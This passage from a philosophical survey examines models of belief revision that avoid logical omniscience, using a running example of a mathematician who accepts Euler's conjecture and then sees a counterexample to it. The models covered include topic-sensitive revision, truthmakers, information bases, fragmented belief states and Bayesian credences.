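She uses a story about Jane, a logic student, to show that people can lose knowledge by learning. Jane's professor, who is rarely wrong, tells her that one claim is a theorem, and a tutor tells her that another is. While doing her homework, Jane works out that the two claims are incompatible. She trusts the professor and gives up the tutor's claim. But the professor had made a mistake and the tutor was right, so Jane has lost knowledge by discovering something true.

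In Silva's basic model, agents never lose knowledge in this way. She offers a variant in which the worlds an agent considers possible depend on the question, so an agent can know something relative to one question but not relative to a larger one. However, Jane lost her knowledge because of a discovery rather than a change of question, and Silva leaves a full account of updating for future work.

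## Revision that depends on what a belief is about

Silva's proposal combined impossible worlds with questions, but Berto tries to use only possible worlds. In the 2018 paper where he objects to Closure, Extensionality and the collapse after an inconsistent input, he also proposes a replacement for AGM. It keeps Grove's spheres and classical logic, and assigns a topic to every sentence.

### Worlds plus topics

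A sentence's topic is what the sentence is about. Berto thinks of topics as situations, or arrangements of objects and properties, but the model uses only how they combine. Any two topics x and y have a fusion, x ⊕ y, which covers both. Fusing a topic with itself adds nothing, and order and grouping make no difference. Topic x is part of topic y, written x ≤ y, if x ⊕ y = y.

Each atomic sentence p has a topic t(p), and the topic of a longer sentence is the fusion of the topics of its atoms. The words "not", "and" and "or" contribute no topic of their own:

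- t(¬p) = t(p)
- t(p and q) = t(p or q) = t(p) ⊕ t(q)

Let f(p) be the set of the most plausible p-worlds, and let [q] again be the set of worlds where q is true. After revising by p, the agent believes q if and only if

f(p) ⊆ [q] and t(q) ≤ t(p)

The first half is Grove's rule. The second half requires that q is about nothing that p is not also about.

Closure fails because logical consequences can introduce new topics. In one of Berto's examples, someone learns that Mike is in New Zealand and comes to believe that he is in Oceania. It follows that he is either in Oceania or on the planet Kepler-442b, but a person who has never heard of Kepler-442b doesn't come to believe that. In another, someone sees a furry animal in the garden and concludes it is a woodchuck. Every woodchuck is necessarily a groundhog, but the person may not know this and so needn't believe there is a groundhog in the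 garden.

Extensionality fails too, because Berto gives equivalent reports different topics. A job applicant may decide to apply when she hears she has a one in three chance of reaching the shortlist, but not when she hears she has a two in three chance of missing it.

An inconsistent input still causes a collapse, but a smaller one. No world makes "snow is white and not white" true, so f selects no worlds, and every sentence q satisfies the first half of the rule. The second half still excludes "grass is purple", because that sentence isn't about snow.

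These agents still follow basic rules of logic. They believe "p and q" after a revision exactly when they believe p and believe q. If they believe q and believe that q can't be true without r, they believe r.

### Clara's topics

Suppose E and C both have the topic of sums of fifth powers, and every world respects arithmetic, as in Berto's treatment of Fermat's Last Theorem. The rule then gives these results for Clara.

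| She revises by | Worlds selected | What she then believes about these topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | the innermost sphere | nothing about fifth powers |
| C | the innermost sphere | every truth about sums of fifth powers, including ¬E |
| E | none | every sentence about sums of fifth powers, true or false |
| E and R | none | every sentence about sums of fifth powers or the weather |

The first two rows improve only slightly on AGM, which treated C and "2 + 2 = 4" as the same information. The equation 1⁵ + 1⁵ + 1⁵ + 1⁵ = 4 is also about sums of fifth powers and true at every world, so learning it would convince Clara that Euler was wrong, just as her friend's equation does. She would also learn every theorem about such sums, including those nobody has proved.

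A modeller could use finer topics and say that C is only about 27, 84, 110, 133 and 144. Then E's topic is no longer part of C's, and Clara can learn C without coming to believe ¬E. Berto (2022), in *Topics of Thought*, describes Aaron Cotnoir's suggestion to let an agent move to closely connected topics. It was meant for imagination, but it would also let Clara get from the five numbers to fifth powers in general. Easier equations would then lead her to ¬E too, unless the modeller connects C, but none of them, to E's topic. Özgün and Cotnoir proved that allowing moves between connected topics doesn't affect which principles of the logic are valid.

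In the third row, Clara first reads Euler's conjecture and accepts it. She comes to believe E, ¬E, C and ¬C, though not that Paris is in Peru. Berto concedes in a footnote that the model allows "small explosion", in which someone who accepts that snow is white and not white, and that grass is green, also comes to believe that grass is not green. The fourth row has the same form. If Clara reads in a letter that Euler was right and that it is raining, and accepts both claims together, she also comes to believe that it isn't raining.

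The 2022 book calls this a very general limitation of the approach and cites Harry Deutsch's complaint that a similar logic commits the fallacy of "making too much out of a small, if nasty, mistake". Berto notes that impossible worlds would remove the problem, but is undecided about whether they make a better theory overall.

Clara's belief about the rain is also missing from the second row. R isn't part of C's topic, so the rule excludes it from what she believes after revising by C. Berto acknowledges that the model doesn't connect the topics of new beliefs with those of earlier ones.

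Besides, Clara's mistake wasn't due to a missing topic. Unlike the person who has never heard of Kepler-442b, she had the relevant concepts. She knows what a fifth power is, understood E when she believed it, and would have understood C if anyone had shown it to her.

Berto later came to a similar view of the job applicant. In typical cases of this kind, people understand both descriptions. Physicians tend to favour surgery for some lung cancer patients when they hear that 90% survive the first month, but not when they hear that 10% die, though they know what survival and mortality are. In a chapter written with Aybüke Özgün, Berto conjectures that the topic of one description is in working memory while the topic of the other stays inactive in long-term memory. This may be right about the physicians, but it doesn't explain Clara's case, because she had never stored C in memory.

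### Topics the agent already understands

Berto's first model says what someone would believe after a revision, but has no separate notion of what she believes now. Özgün and Berto, in *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, add one. They give the agent a topic b, which covers everything she already understands. She believes p if p is true at all the most plausible worlds and t(p) ≤ b. After learning p, she would believe q if

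f(p) ⊆ [q] and t(q) ≤ b ⊕ t(p)

Clara can now keep her belief about the rain when she learns C, because the weather is among the topics she understands. But the same change makes impossible inputs more damaging. There are still no E-worlds, so if she learned E, she would believe every sentence about every topic she understands. That includes "Paris is in Peru", which she would not have come to believe in the earlier model.

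Under the definition of plain belief, Clara can't start out believing E. At least one world is always among the most plausible, and E is false at every world, so Clara doesn't believe E and neither did Euler. For the same reason, the definition implies that anyone who understands E believes that it is false.

Özgün and Berto say that their agents don't know all a priori truths, meaning truths that one can know without observation. But they prove that the agents believe every a priori truth whose topic they have grasped. An agent can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 and not Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, if it has no idea about equations of that kind. Özgün and Berto call their agents "computationally unbounded", and they suggest that limits of time and space may be the most compelling reason why real people aren't omniscient. They leave those limits, and so cases like Clara's 23 steps of arithmetic,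 to other work such as Solaki's.

They also describe how the whole belief state changes when new information arrives. Revising by p has two effects:

1. All the p-worlds become more plausible than all the other worlds, and the order within each group stays the same.
2. The topic b grows to b ⊕ t(p).

Mathematical information can't produce the first effect. If p is a theorem, every world is already a p-world, and if p is refutable, there are no p-worlds to move. Such information can only widen the range of topics.

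This makes it possible to learn mathematics, which AGM did not allow, but in a strange way. A student who has never heard of prime numbers doesn't believe that there are infinitely many. When she follows Euclid's proof, she grasps the topic and comes to believe the theorem. She would have believed it just as firmly if someone had only told her what a prime number is. A teacher who told her that there are exactly ten primes would have taught her the same theorem, because the false claim has the right topic and doesn't change how the worlds are ordered.

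Nothing in the model makes b shrink, so the mathematicians of 1890 would have gone on believing the four-colour theorem.

Adding worlds where E is true would avoid these results, but Clara's change of mind would then depend on the extra worlds rather than on topics.

### Information about what might be true

Extensionality may be wrong even for agents who never miss a consequence, as Stephan Krämer argues in a 2022 essay reprinted in *Grounds and Truthmakers* (Krämer 2023). His argument adapts a puzzle about conditionals that Kit Fine devised.

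Dom believes that an infinite row of dominoes is standing, and that each domino can only fall to the right. If he learned that domino 5 had fallen, he would conclude that domino 5 and all later dominoes had fallen, and that dominoes 1 to 4 were still standing. He would reason the same way about any other domino. Now he learns only that at least one domino has fallen. He ought to be able to accept this and stop being sure that domino 1 is standing.

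Grove's method gives him no answer. Let wₙ be the world where stone n and all later stones have fallen and the earlier ones are standing:

1. Stone 2 has fallen in both w₁ and w₂.
2. If Dom learned that stone 2 had fallen, he would move to w₂ and rule out w₁, so w₂ must be more plausible than w₁.
3. For the same reason, w₃ is more plausible than w₂, w₄ is more plausible than w₃, and so on without end.
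4. So no world where some stone has fallen is the most plausible one, and there is no smallest sphere for Dom to stop at.

One might object that if stone 2 has fallen, Dom should suspect that stone 1 knocked it over. Krämer therefore gives a second version, with matches that can't affect each other. Let Fₙ be the claim that someone struck every match, but match n and all later ones were wet and didn't light. Learning F₂ gives an agent no reason to think that match 1 was wet, so he can go on rejecting F₁.

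This version also shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on infinity. F₁ implies F₂, because if all the matches were wet, then all the matches from the second onwards were wet. "F₁ or F₂" is therefore logically equivalent to F₂. Yet someone who learns "F₁ or F₂" can reasonably start to wonder whether the first match was wet too. Under extensionality, they must respond to F₂ in the same way.

In a more everyday example from Krämer, a doctor examines a patient's ankle and says either "your ankle is sprained" or "your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken". The two statements are logically equivalent, and the patient may know that they are. He can go on believing that the ankle isn't broken if he hears the first, but he should stop believing it if he hears the second. He hasn't overlooked any consequence in either case. According to Krämer, we learn from new information what might be true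 as well as what must be true, and the two statements differ in what they present as possible.

To represent this difference, Krämer uses truthmakers, which are states that make a sentence true. A state is usually much smaller than a world, and states can combine. An exact truthmaker contains nothing irrelevant to the sentence, so the state of its being sunny and cold in New York is not an exact truthmaker of "it is sunny in New York". A truthmaker of "p and q" combines a truthmaker of p with a truthmaker of q, and a truthmaker of either p or q is also a truthmaker of "p or q". "Sprained" therefore has one kind of exact truthmaker, a sprain, and "sprained, or sprained and broken" has two, a sprain and a sprain combined with a break.

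Revision then takes place in two stages. First, the agent starts with a set of possible worlds and works out how each truthmaker of the new information would change each world. A transition relation, which the modeller supplies, records the results. Second, the agent keeps the most plausible of all these results.

For Dom, the state of stone n having fallen leads only to wₙ. He can find all these worlds equally plausible. If he learns that stone 2 has fallen, he still moves only to w₂, because that state gives him no reason to change his mind about stone 1. If he learns that some stone has fallen, he moves to all the worlds w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and no longer has a view about stone 1. Krämer proves that the theory keeps natural versions of the basic AGM postulates, except Extensionality.

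A defender of Extensionality can reply that the patient also learns which words the doctor used, so the total information differs in the two cases. That seems a good reply to the ankle example. It is less clear how it would help with Dom's case, since adding the source of his information doesn't by itself produce a most plausible world.

Krämer's theory concerns ideally rational agents, so it doesn't fit Clara. It would represent her beliefs as a set of possible worlds, and E is true in none of them. Learning C would change nothing, because C is already true in every world in the set. The theory allows just one impossible state, mainly for technical convenience, and that state would have to be the truthmaker of both E and "7 is even". Krämer notes that other uses of truthmakers allow many impossible states, and suspects that it would be better to represent beliefs by their truthmakers too.

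A theory extended in both ways might be useful in mathematics. Suppose a mathematician tells Clara that Euler was wrong about fourth powers, or about both fourth and fifth powers. This is logically equivalent to saying that he was wrong about fourth powers. But the longer statement gives her a reason to suspend judgment about E, which the shorter one wouldn't have done, at least not in the same way.

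### Beliefs computed from information

Bozdag (2022), in *A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision Based on Information Bases*, starts from the information a person has, which may be incomplete or contradictory, and works out her beliefs from that. Pieces of information are situations. A situation can support p, ¬p, both or neither, and situations can combine into larger ones. Two situations are incompatible if one supports a sentence and the other supports its negation. The agent's beliefs depend on three steps:

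1. Find the largest groups of situations within her information that contain no incompatible members.
2. Keep the groups she prefers most.
3. She believes p if every remaining group has a situation that supports p.

In Bozdag's example, a detective is investigating the theft of a book from a private library. She has information that there are only two keys and that the butler has one. She also has information that the maid has the other key and the gardener doesn't, and that the gardener has it and the maid doesn't. Her information has two largest consistent groups, each containing one of these conflicting claims, and she prefers neither group. She therefore believes that the butler has a key and that exactly one of the maid and the gardener has the other.

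Clara's case fits this model quite well. As before, W is "searching for four such powers would waste time", V is "I will do something else this evening", and D is "my computer is broken".

| Source | What the situation supports |
|---|---|
| Euler's book, and what she inferred from it | E, W, V |
| The window | R |
| The computer | D, V |
| Her friend's sum | C, ¬E |

She starts with only the first three situations, which are compatible, so she believes everything they support. A situation doesn't have to contain C just because C follows from her axioms, so she can accept the axioms as well. When she adds the sum, it conflicts with the situation from Euler's book. She now has two largest consistent groups of situations, one with the book and one with the sum, and both contain the window and the computer. If she prefers the group with the sum, she believes C, ¬E, R, D and V, and gives up E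 and W. If she has no preference, she suspends judgement about E and still believes that it is raining.

She had W only as part of a package with E, so she gives W up. Bozdag argues that pieces of information are often accepted or rejected together in this way, as when someone rejects a reasonable-looking claim because it appeared in a newspaper she distrusts. Belief in the four-colour theorem can follow the same pattern. Suppose a mathematician in 1885 has one situation that supports both "Kempe's proof is sound" and the theorem, and another that supports his axioms. In 1890 he adds the information that the proof is not sound, and prefers it to what he had before. He stops believing the theorem but keeps the axioms, and he doesn't come to believe that the theorem is false.

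Bozdag's model handles Clara's case better than the topic-based models do, without using topics. It treats her beliefs much as a belief base would, except that her stated beliefs come in packages and accepting both Euler's conjecture and the axioms doesn't make everything follow. When she sees that it is dry, the new information conflicts only with her beliefs about the rain. On a belief base with classical logic, she would also have had to give up either the conjecture or her axioms.

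Much of the result still depends on the modeller's choices. The modeller has to put ¬E in the same situation as C, or Clara would end up believing both C and E. The preference for the sum over the book is also an input to the model. Bozdag defines revision as a change to the agent's information and preferences, from which the new beliefs follow, but leaves contraction for later work. The mathematician of 1890 can withdraw the theorem only because he learned something that conflicts with the body of information that included it.

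It also follows, oddly, that people whose information is consistent believe a simple "either … or" claim only if they believe one of its halves. Bozdag recognises that this looks wrong, since the detective might have had a single reliable report that either the maid or the gardener has a key. The restriction is serious in mathematics, where a proof can establish that one of two cases holds without showing which. Clara couldn't believe that Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false until she had made up her mind about the conjecture.

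## Keeping possible worlds: beliefs about sentences and divided belief states

Impossible worlds, topics and truthmakers all give a belief a finer content than the set of possible worlds where it is true. Robert Stalnaker thought that beliefs don't need this. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that he understood a belief much like a thermometer reading. A person who believes p is in a state that, under the best conditions, they are in only if p is true, and because it is true. If p implies q, a state that tracks p in this way also tracks q. Since 2 + 2 = 4 in every possible world, any state tracks it. On this view, everyone believes every necessary truth, and nobody believes a necessary falsehood.

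Clara therefore never believed that Euler was right about fifth powers, and Stalnaker owes us another account of her mistake.

### Beliefs about sentences

He proposes that she was wrong about a sentence. Which claim a sentence expresses is contingent, because people could have used the words differently. If English speakers used "four" for the number two, E would mean that no fifth power is a sum of two positive fifth powers, which is true. Let E* be the claim that the sentence E expresses a truth, and C* the same claim about the sentence C. Both are contingent, like R. When we say that Clara believes E, we are reporting that she believes E*.

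AGM now applies to her without any change. All the worlds in this table are possible.

| World | Is sentence E true there? | Is sentence C true there? | Raining? | First appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | yes | no | yes | innermost sphere |
| v₂ | no | yes | yes | second sphere |
| v₃ | yes | no | no | second sphere |
| v₄ | no | yes | no | third sphere |
| v₅ | yes | yes | yes | third sphere |

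At first she believes E* and R. When her friend shows her the equation, she learns C* and moves to v₂, so she gives up E* and still believes that it is raining. If she had instead seen that it was dry, she would have moved to v₃ and kept E*. World v₅, where "four" might mean two, is farther out because she is sure what "four" means.

The earlier trivial results disappear too, even if Cn includes all of arithmetic. C* is not equivalent to the claim that "2 + 2 = 4" expresses a truth, so Extensionality no longer treats them as the same information. The mathematicians of 1890 could stop believing that the sentence about four colours expressed a truth, and Brouwer could do the same with "p or not p".

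The obvious objection is that mathematics isn't about English. Zeynep Soysal accepts the consequence, and defended the view that pure mathematics conveys only linguistic information in a talk described in the University of Rochester's *Math is about words, actually* (2025). But *Idle Questions*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, raises a difficulty for some uses of the proposal. Chip is deciding whether to change the security code on his bank card to a prime number. He cares whether the number is prime, and the truth of the English sentence "the code is prime" matters to him only as a sign of that. Clara's interest in Euler was similar. Euler also wrote in Latin, so on this view he and Clara had beliefs about different sentences, and we need a further account of what they agreed about.

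### Field's objection

A more damaging objection is that Clara knows what her words mean. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker’s theory of belief ascriptions*, gives a short version that uses Fermat's Last Theorem. Adapted to Clara, it runs:

1. Clara believes that the sentence E means that no fifth power is a sum of four positive fifth powers.
2. There is no possible world where that is so. The sentence E is therefore false at every world where it has this meaning.
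3. If beliefs are sets of possible worlds, Clara believes whatever is true at all the worlds compatible with her beliefs.
4. So she believes that the sentence E is false, and she believed it before her friend said anything.

Stalnaker can reject the first step. In his view, people who fail to see that a claim is necessary don't realize which claim their words express. Clara understands E well enough to discuss it but doesn't know that it expresses the impossible claim.

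Hartry Field, among others, took this point further. Even if Clara doesn't know what the whole sentence expresses, she knows what "fifth power", "sum" and "four" mean and how English combines them. These contingent facts about language together determine what the sentence expresses and whether it is true, so she isn't ignorant of any contingent fact that could explain her mistake.

Stalnaker put a version of the problem to himself. Suppose he is familiar with a system of logic. He knows that each axiom expresses a necessary truth, and that the rules derive only sentences that express necessary truths from other sentences that do. It follows that each theorem expresses a necessary truth. If his knowledge contains all its consequences, he knows this about every theorem. "But of course I know no such thing," he wrote. Bjerring and Tang report that he credited versions of the objection to Lawrence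 Powers and Saul Kripke as well as Field.

He answered by giving up the assumption that a person has only one belief state. Someone can be disposed to act on one body of information in some situations and on a different one in others. Each body of information is a set of possible worlds, so each is consistent and contains all its own consequences. But if Clara has the meaning of "fifth power" in one and the rules of multiplication in another, she needn't believe what follows only from the two together.

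### Divided belief states

David Lewis gave the standard example in 1982. He used to believe three things about Princeton: Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. They can't all be true, so AGM, with a little geometry in Cn, would have given him the absurd belief set. But different parts of his beliefs guided him in different situations, and he never acted on all three at once. When he finally put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

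Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turned this idea into a theory of decision. They begin with two people trying to complete an English word with four blanks followed by MT. Both can spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it. To describe the other, we have to say what her information is available for. She can use it to write a letter or to answer the question "Is 'dreamt' a word ending in MT?", but not to fill in the blanks.

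Their model represents a person by a table. Each row pairs a kind of situation with the information available to her in it, and she chooses whatever is best given that information. All the worlds in the model are possible, but in some of them people use "and" or "not" in non-standard ways. A row can therefore leave open what a complicated contradiction means, and so whether it is true.

Competence is a property of the whole table. In each situation, a competent person knows the obvious facts about the sentences she is attending to. If these include "it is sunny" and "it is windy", she knows that "it is sunny and windy" is true exactly when both are. No single row has to contain every such fact, so the earlier argument that competence implies omniscience doesn't apply to any row.

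Reasoning is then a series of shifts in attention. Elga and Rayo imagine that Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

S means that it is sunny, and W means that it is windy. The sentence amounts to saying that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both sunny and windy. Watson doesn't see this at first. He looks at "S and not W", then at the first bracket, and so on. Each time, another fact about the words becomes obvious to him, and he adds it to every row of his table. Eventually he sees that the sentence can't be true, and he refuses the bet.

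Wolfgang Schwarz prefers models of this kind to impossible worlds because he thinks the problem is one of access. If he makes a chess move without noticing that it allows an easy checkmate, he doesn't seem to have had in mind an impossible situation where the move was safe. It is hard to say what that situation would be like, such as whether the opponent's bishop would be unable to move.

### Bringing two parts into contact

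Suppose Clara has done her friend's sum as a multiplication exercise and hasn't yet thought about Euler. Her information is in three parts. W again means "searching for four such powers would waste time", and V means "I will do something else this evening".

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Talking about Euler | E*, R, W |
| Checking sums | C*, R |
| Planning the evening | V, R |

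Each part is consistent. She would tell a friend that Euler was right and, a minute later, tell another that the equation is correct. She considers the two beliefs together only when she asks whether the equation is an exception to the conjecture. It then becomes obvious to her that E* and C* aren't both true (fact N).

Elga and Rayo's rule for reasoning can't always complete the correction. When new information becomes obvious, each part of the belief state discards the worlds where that information is false and adjusts its probabilities to match. Elga and Rayo assume that no part has already given the new information probability 0. But if the Euler part is certain of E*, it has no worlds left once C* and N become obvious. They present the rule as a simplified model and leave such cases out.

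AGM applies here because each part is an ordinary belief set. Let K₁ be the Euler part and K₂ the part for sums. Clara can revise K₁ by "C* and N". In a suitable plausibility order, the nearest worlds are ones where it is raining and the sentence E is false, so she gives up E* and keeps R. She also gives up W if a search is worthwhile in at least one of those worlds.

She could also revise K₂ by "E* and N", which would make her reject the sum and keep the conjecture. AGM allows either revision, because Success gives priority to whatever the reviser treats as new. Dividing her beliefs doesn't settle which part she should use to correct the other. Here she has good reason to trust the sum, because she checked it herself, whereas she took E from a book. Bringing the parts together can also lead to corrections in both, as when Lewis corrected both of his beliefs about direction and kept his belief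 that the street and the railroad were parallel.

The third row is a problem. Clara had made other plans for this evening because she thought a search would be pointless. If those plans are in a part of their own, correcting K₁ doesn't affect them, and she spends the evening as if Euler had been right. Real people do this, so the model may describe them well. But it fails the test that a conclusion should be given up when its support is, unless she also connects the third part to the others.

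### A falsehood inside one part

So far the parts have contained claims about sentences. If one part contained E itself, no possible world would fit it, and that part would become the absurd belief set. The other parts would be unaffected, so Clara could still plan her evening sensibly, but whenever she talked about Euler she would be committed to every claim, including that Paris is in Peru.

Elga and Rayo avoid this by not putting the falsehood in any row. Their example is Frege just before Russell's letter arrived. He believed that every concept has an extension, or roughly that every condition has a class. No row of his table gives that claim any probability, because it is true in no possible world. They say he still believed it, because belief depends on the whole table. We can rightly say that someone has certain beliefs if those beliefs and the table predict similar behaviour. In Frege's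 case, this behaviour was mostly linguistic, such as asserting the principle and drawing inferences from it.

The crossword example supports looking at the whole table. If one row were enough for belief, the person who is stuck would believe both that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling and that it isn't. If belief required every row, she wouldn't believe she could spell it.

But people don't always express false mathematical beliefs in words. Bjerring and Tang describe an example of Field's in which one person, who thinks it is possible to trisect a 60-degree angle, reaches for a compass, while another, who thinks a certain map needs more than four colours, reaches for coloured pencils. Field doubted that their attitudes to sentences could explain this difference, and he thought that dividing their beliefs would hardly do better. A defender can reply that each person connects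 the sentence with a procedure for testing it. That may work for these two, but then the connection explains much of the difference.

Omniscience is still a danger when a part contains E* instead of E. Bjerring and Tang argue that it returns inside each part, by the same line-by-line reasoning as in the collapse argument. If Clara knows, within one part, that certain sentences are true and which inference rules apply to them, she also knows, within that part, everything that follows by those rules, however long the proof.

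If Clara's axioms and rules of calculation are in the same part as E*, that part implies that the sentence E is false. The part then has no worlds left, so she has the same problem she had with AGM. Even two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" can yield theorems far too complicated for an ordinary person to recognise.

One response is to divide a person's belief state so finely that the premises and rules are never in the same part. Bjerring and Tang think this is psychologically implausible and would also eliminate logical competence. On this view, someone could believe that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and we still couldn't predict that she would conclude that Rome has many fountains.

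Another response is that a person can know a rule in general without recognising each instance of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that people usually miss an instance because they misread the form of a sentence, and we are assuming that Clara understands every line. They think Elga and Rayo's model faces the same objection. But Elga and Rayo can explain that Clara misses the instance because she isn't attending to the line. This is plausible for a sum with 23 steps, since nobody can attend to them all at once.

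Separate stores of information explain Clara's case less well than the crossword case. The person stuck on the crossword already had the word in memory, but Clara had never worked out C. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes divided beliefs from limits on how people process what they represent, and Clara's ignorance of C seems to come from a limit on processing. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, also finds that dividing beliefs is not enough. She keeps the view that mathematical beliefs are about sentences, but combines it with a computational model of belief.

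### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, objects to Elga and Rayo's model for a different reason. In their model, the situations in which a belief guides action need not be related to what the belief is about. Yet if Mary eats beans every day, we accept her belief that beans will keep her healthy as a full explanation. It wouldn't be one if beliefs guided people only sometimes. Hoek wants the content of a belief to determine when a person acts on it.

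He treats a belief as an answer to a question. A question Q divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer, and a belief is a pair ⟨Q, A⟩, where A is the set of groups that the person hasn't ruled out. She acts on the belief when she faces a choice whose outcome depends on Q. A question R is part of Q if every complete answer to Q settles R. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", for example. Two rules connect a person's beliefs:

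- If she believes an answer to Q, she also believes whatever it implies about any question that is part of Q.
- If she believes A in answer to Q and B in answer to R, and R is part of Q, she believes "A and B" in answer to Q.

Hoek's example is Mandy, who guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. Then someone mentions Detroit, and she remembers that Detroit alone had over 200. In a second version, nobody mentions Detroit, and she hears and believes that Michigan had only 120 murders. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, but she doesn't believe a contradiction, because neither the question about Michigan nor the one about Detroit is part of the other. If she asks herself about both together, every possible answer gives Michigan at least as many murders as Detroit. Her old answers can't both fit, so she has to revise one. Hoek defines how to add an answer but not how to choose which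 one to give up.

This is a better account of contact than a bare table of situations, because it predicts what will bring two beliefs together. But it doesn't yet apply to Clara. All possible worlds agree about fifth powers, so the question whether E is true has only one possible answer. Believing E would mean believing a contradiction, which Hoek's theory rules out. The theory rules out Ben's belief that 91 is prime for the same reason.

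Kipper and colleagues make this point with the example of Chip, whose card has the code 107. If Chip believes "107" in answer to "What is the code?", he must also believe that the code is prime, and even that it is the 28th prime, because any possible code settles whether it is prime and which prime it is. If he believed that 107 is not prime, he would believe that it both is and isn't prime.

Hoek could add impossible worlds, but they would include worlds where it is 5 July and not July. The month would then no longer be part of the date, and his two rules would have nothing to apply to. He could also let the questions concern sentences. Clara could then believe E* in answer to "Is the sentence E true?" and C* in answer to "Is the sentence C true?", and discover the conflict by asking both questions together. But suppose a mathematician considers which sentences of arithmetic are true, and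 accepts that all the axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. By Hoek's first rule, the mathematician must believe every theorem.

Kipper and colleagues suggest that belief depends on all kinds of circumstances, including panic and loud music as well as questions. This makes the theory more realistic, but it loses some of the predictability that Hoek wanted.

### The charge of overfitting

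Timothy Williamson defends possible worlds by attacking the evidence for anything finer. In statistics, a curve overfits when it has so many adjustable parameters that it passes through every data point, including the mistaken ones. Berto (2024), in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, sets out Williamson's case that theories with impossible worlds or topics do the same. The argument has four premises:

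1. The case for finer contents rests mainly on examples in which people accept one sentence and reject another that is true at the same possible worlds.
2. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any data. We should therefore add parts only after checking whether errors in the data would explain them equally well.
3. People judge such sentences with mental shortcuts, which are usually reliable but sometimes go wrong.
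4. Errors of this kind can explain the examples.

Williamson concludes that the examples don't justify finer-grained contents, because adding them treats errors caused by a shortcut as features of meaning.

For the third premise, Williamson uses Kripke's story of Pierre. Pierre grows up in France and sincerely says, in French, that London is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London without realising that it is the same city, learns English there, and denies the English sentence "London is pretty". We normally take people to believe what they sincerely assent to. By that standard Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, though he has made no mistake in logic. Williamson explains that the standard is a useful shortcut that fails here. We apply the same shortcut when we say that Clara believed E.

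An example about foxes supports the fourth premise. "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" sounds right, and "Vera is a female fox because she is a vixen" sounds wrong. But "vixen" just means "female fox", so the two clauses in each sentence can't differ in content. According to Williamson, we expect an explanation to go from familiar words to less familiar ones, and we mistake this for a difference in the sentences' content.

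Berto replies that a theory can also underfit, by ignoring good data. "2 + 2 = 4", "3 + 3 = 6" and "equilateral triangles have equal angles" are true at the same worlds, but they seem to say different things. The first two have the same grammar and equally familiar words, and nobody is offering any of the three as an explanation, so the account of the vixen doesn't carry over. The impression also survives reflection, unlike the judgment that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. People who make that judgment usually see their mistake once someone explains it, but it is hard to think of an explanation that would convince them that the three sentences say the same thing.

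Berto adds that his opponents have the harder task. One good pair of sentences is enough to show that some contents are finer than sets of worlds, so Williamson has to explain away every pair. Berto also suspects that a complete account of the shortcuts would have to explain how people judge long sentences from their parts, and would then look like a theory of meaning.

Berto makes a good case that Williamson's examples don't settle the matter. But Berto's own theory, which adds only a topic to each set of worlds, still can't represent Clara's belief in E without a local explosion. Divided belief states are open to the charge too, since the modeller decides how many parts there are and when each one is active. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that, if the situations are too specific, their table just lists what a person is disposed to do.

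Even so, Clara's case doesn't depend only on our judgements about sentences. Before she saw the equation, she would have told a friend not to waste computer time on a search, but afterwards she wouldn't have. A faulty shortcut might lead us to misdescribe the belief behind her advice, but it can't explain why the advice changed.

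## Degrees of belief in mathematical claims

Clara's advice about the search also depended on how sure she was. If she was 95% sure that Euler was right, she might have told a friend not to spend a month of computer time looking for an exception, but seen no harm in an hour. A belief set can't represent this, because it either contains E or doesn't. Bayesians instead measure belief by credences, which run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and require them to obey the rules of probability. Someone who learns p then adjusts her other credences by conditioning:

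Pr(q | p) = Pr(q and p) / Pr(p)

The rules of probability give every logical truth probability 1. If logic includes arithmetic, Pr(C) = 1 and Pr(E) = 0, so Clara can't be even 1% sure of E. Learning C changes none of her credences, because it only divides them by 1, but the result of learning E is undefined, because it would mean dividing by 0. Karl Popper devised a version of probability that defines this result, but in it every claim has probability 1 given a contradiction, which amounts to the absurd belief set.

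Moving arithmetic out of the logic doesn't help Clara. Her axioms A still imply C by logic alone, so she must be at least as confident of C as of A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

### Coherence with what someone has worked out

The best-known argument for the rules of probability is about betting. If Clara has a credence of 0.95 in E, a false arithmetical claim, she should be willing to pay up to £95 for a bet that pays £100 if E is true. E is true in no possible world, so she is certain to lose her money and, by this argument, her credence is irrational. But a bookmaker can exploit her only by knowing some arithmetic that she doesn't, and ignorance isn't usually irrational. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian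 Confirmation Theory*, Garber compares not knowing the smallest prime above one million with not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He thinks it absurd to call only the first kind of ignorance irrational.

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed changing which worlds count in the argument. Pettigrew (2020) develops this idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A world is personally possible for someone if she hasn't yet ruled it out by observation, calculation or any other means. Her credences are irrational only if they commit her to bets that lose money in every personally possible world. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, she avoids such bets exactly when she could divide a total weight of 1 among those worlds so that her credence in each claim equals the combined weight of the worlds where it is true.

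For the reader who finds C in a puzzle book and doesn't connect it with Euler, all four combinations of truth values for E and C are personally possible, so he may have a credence of 0.95 in each. Once he notices that C is an exception to E, even if he hasn't checked the arithmetic in C, he rules out the worlds where both are true, and his two credences can then add up to no more than 1.

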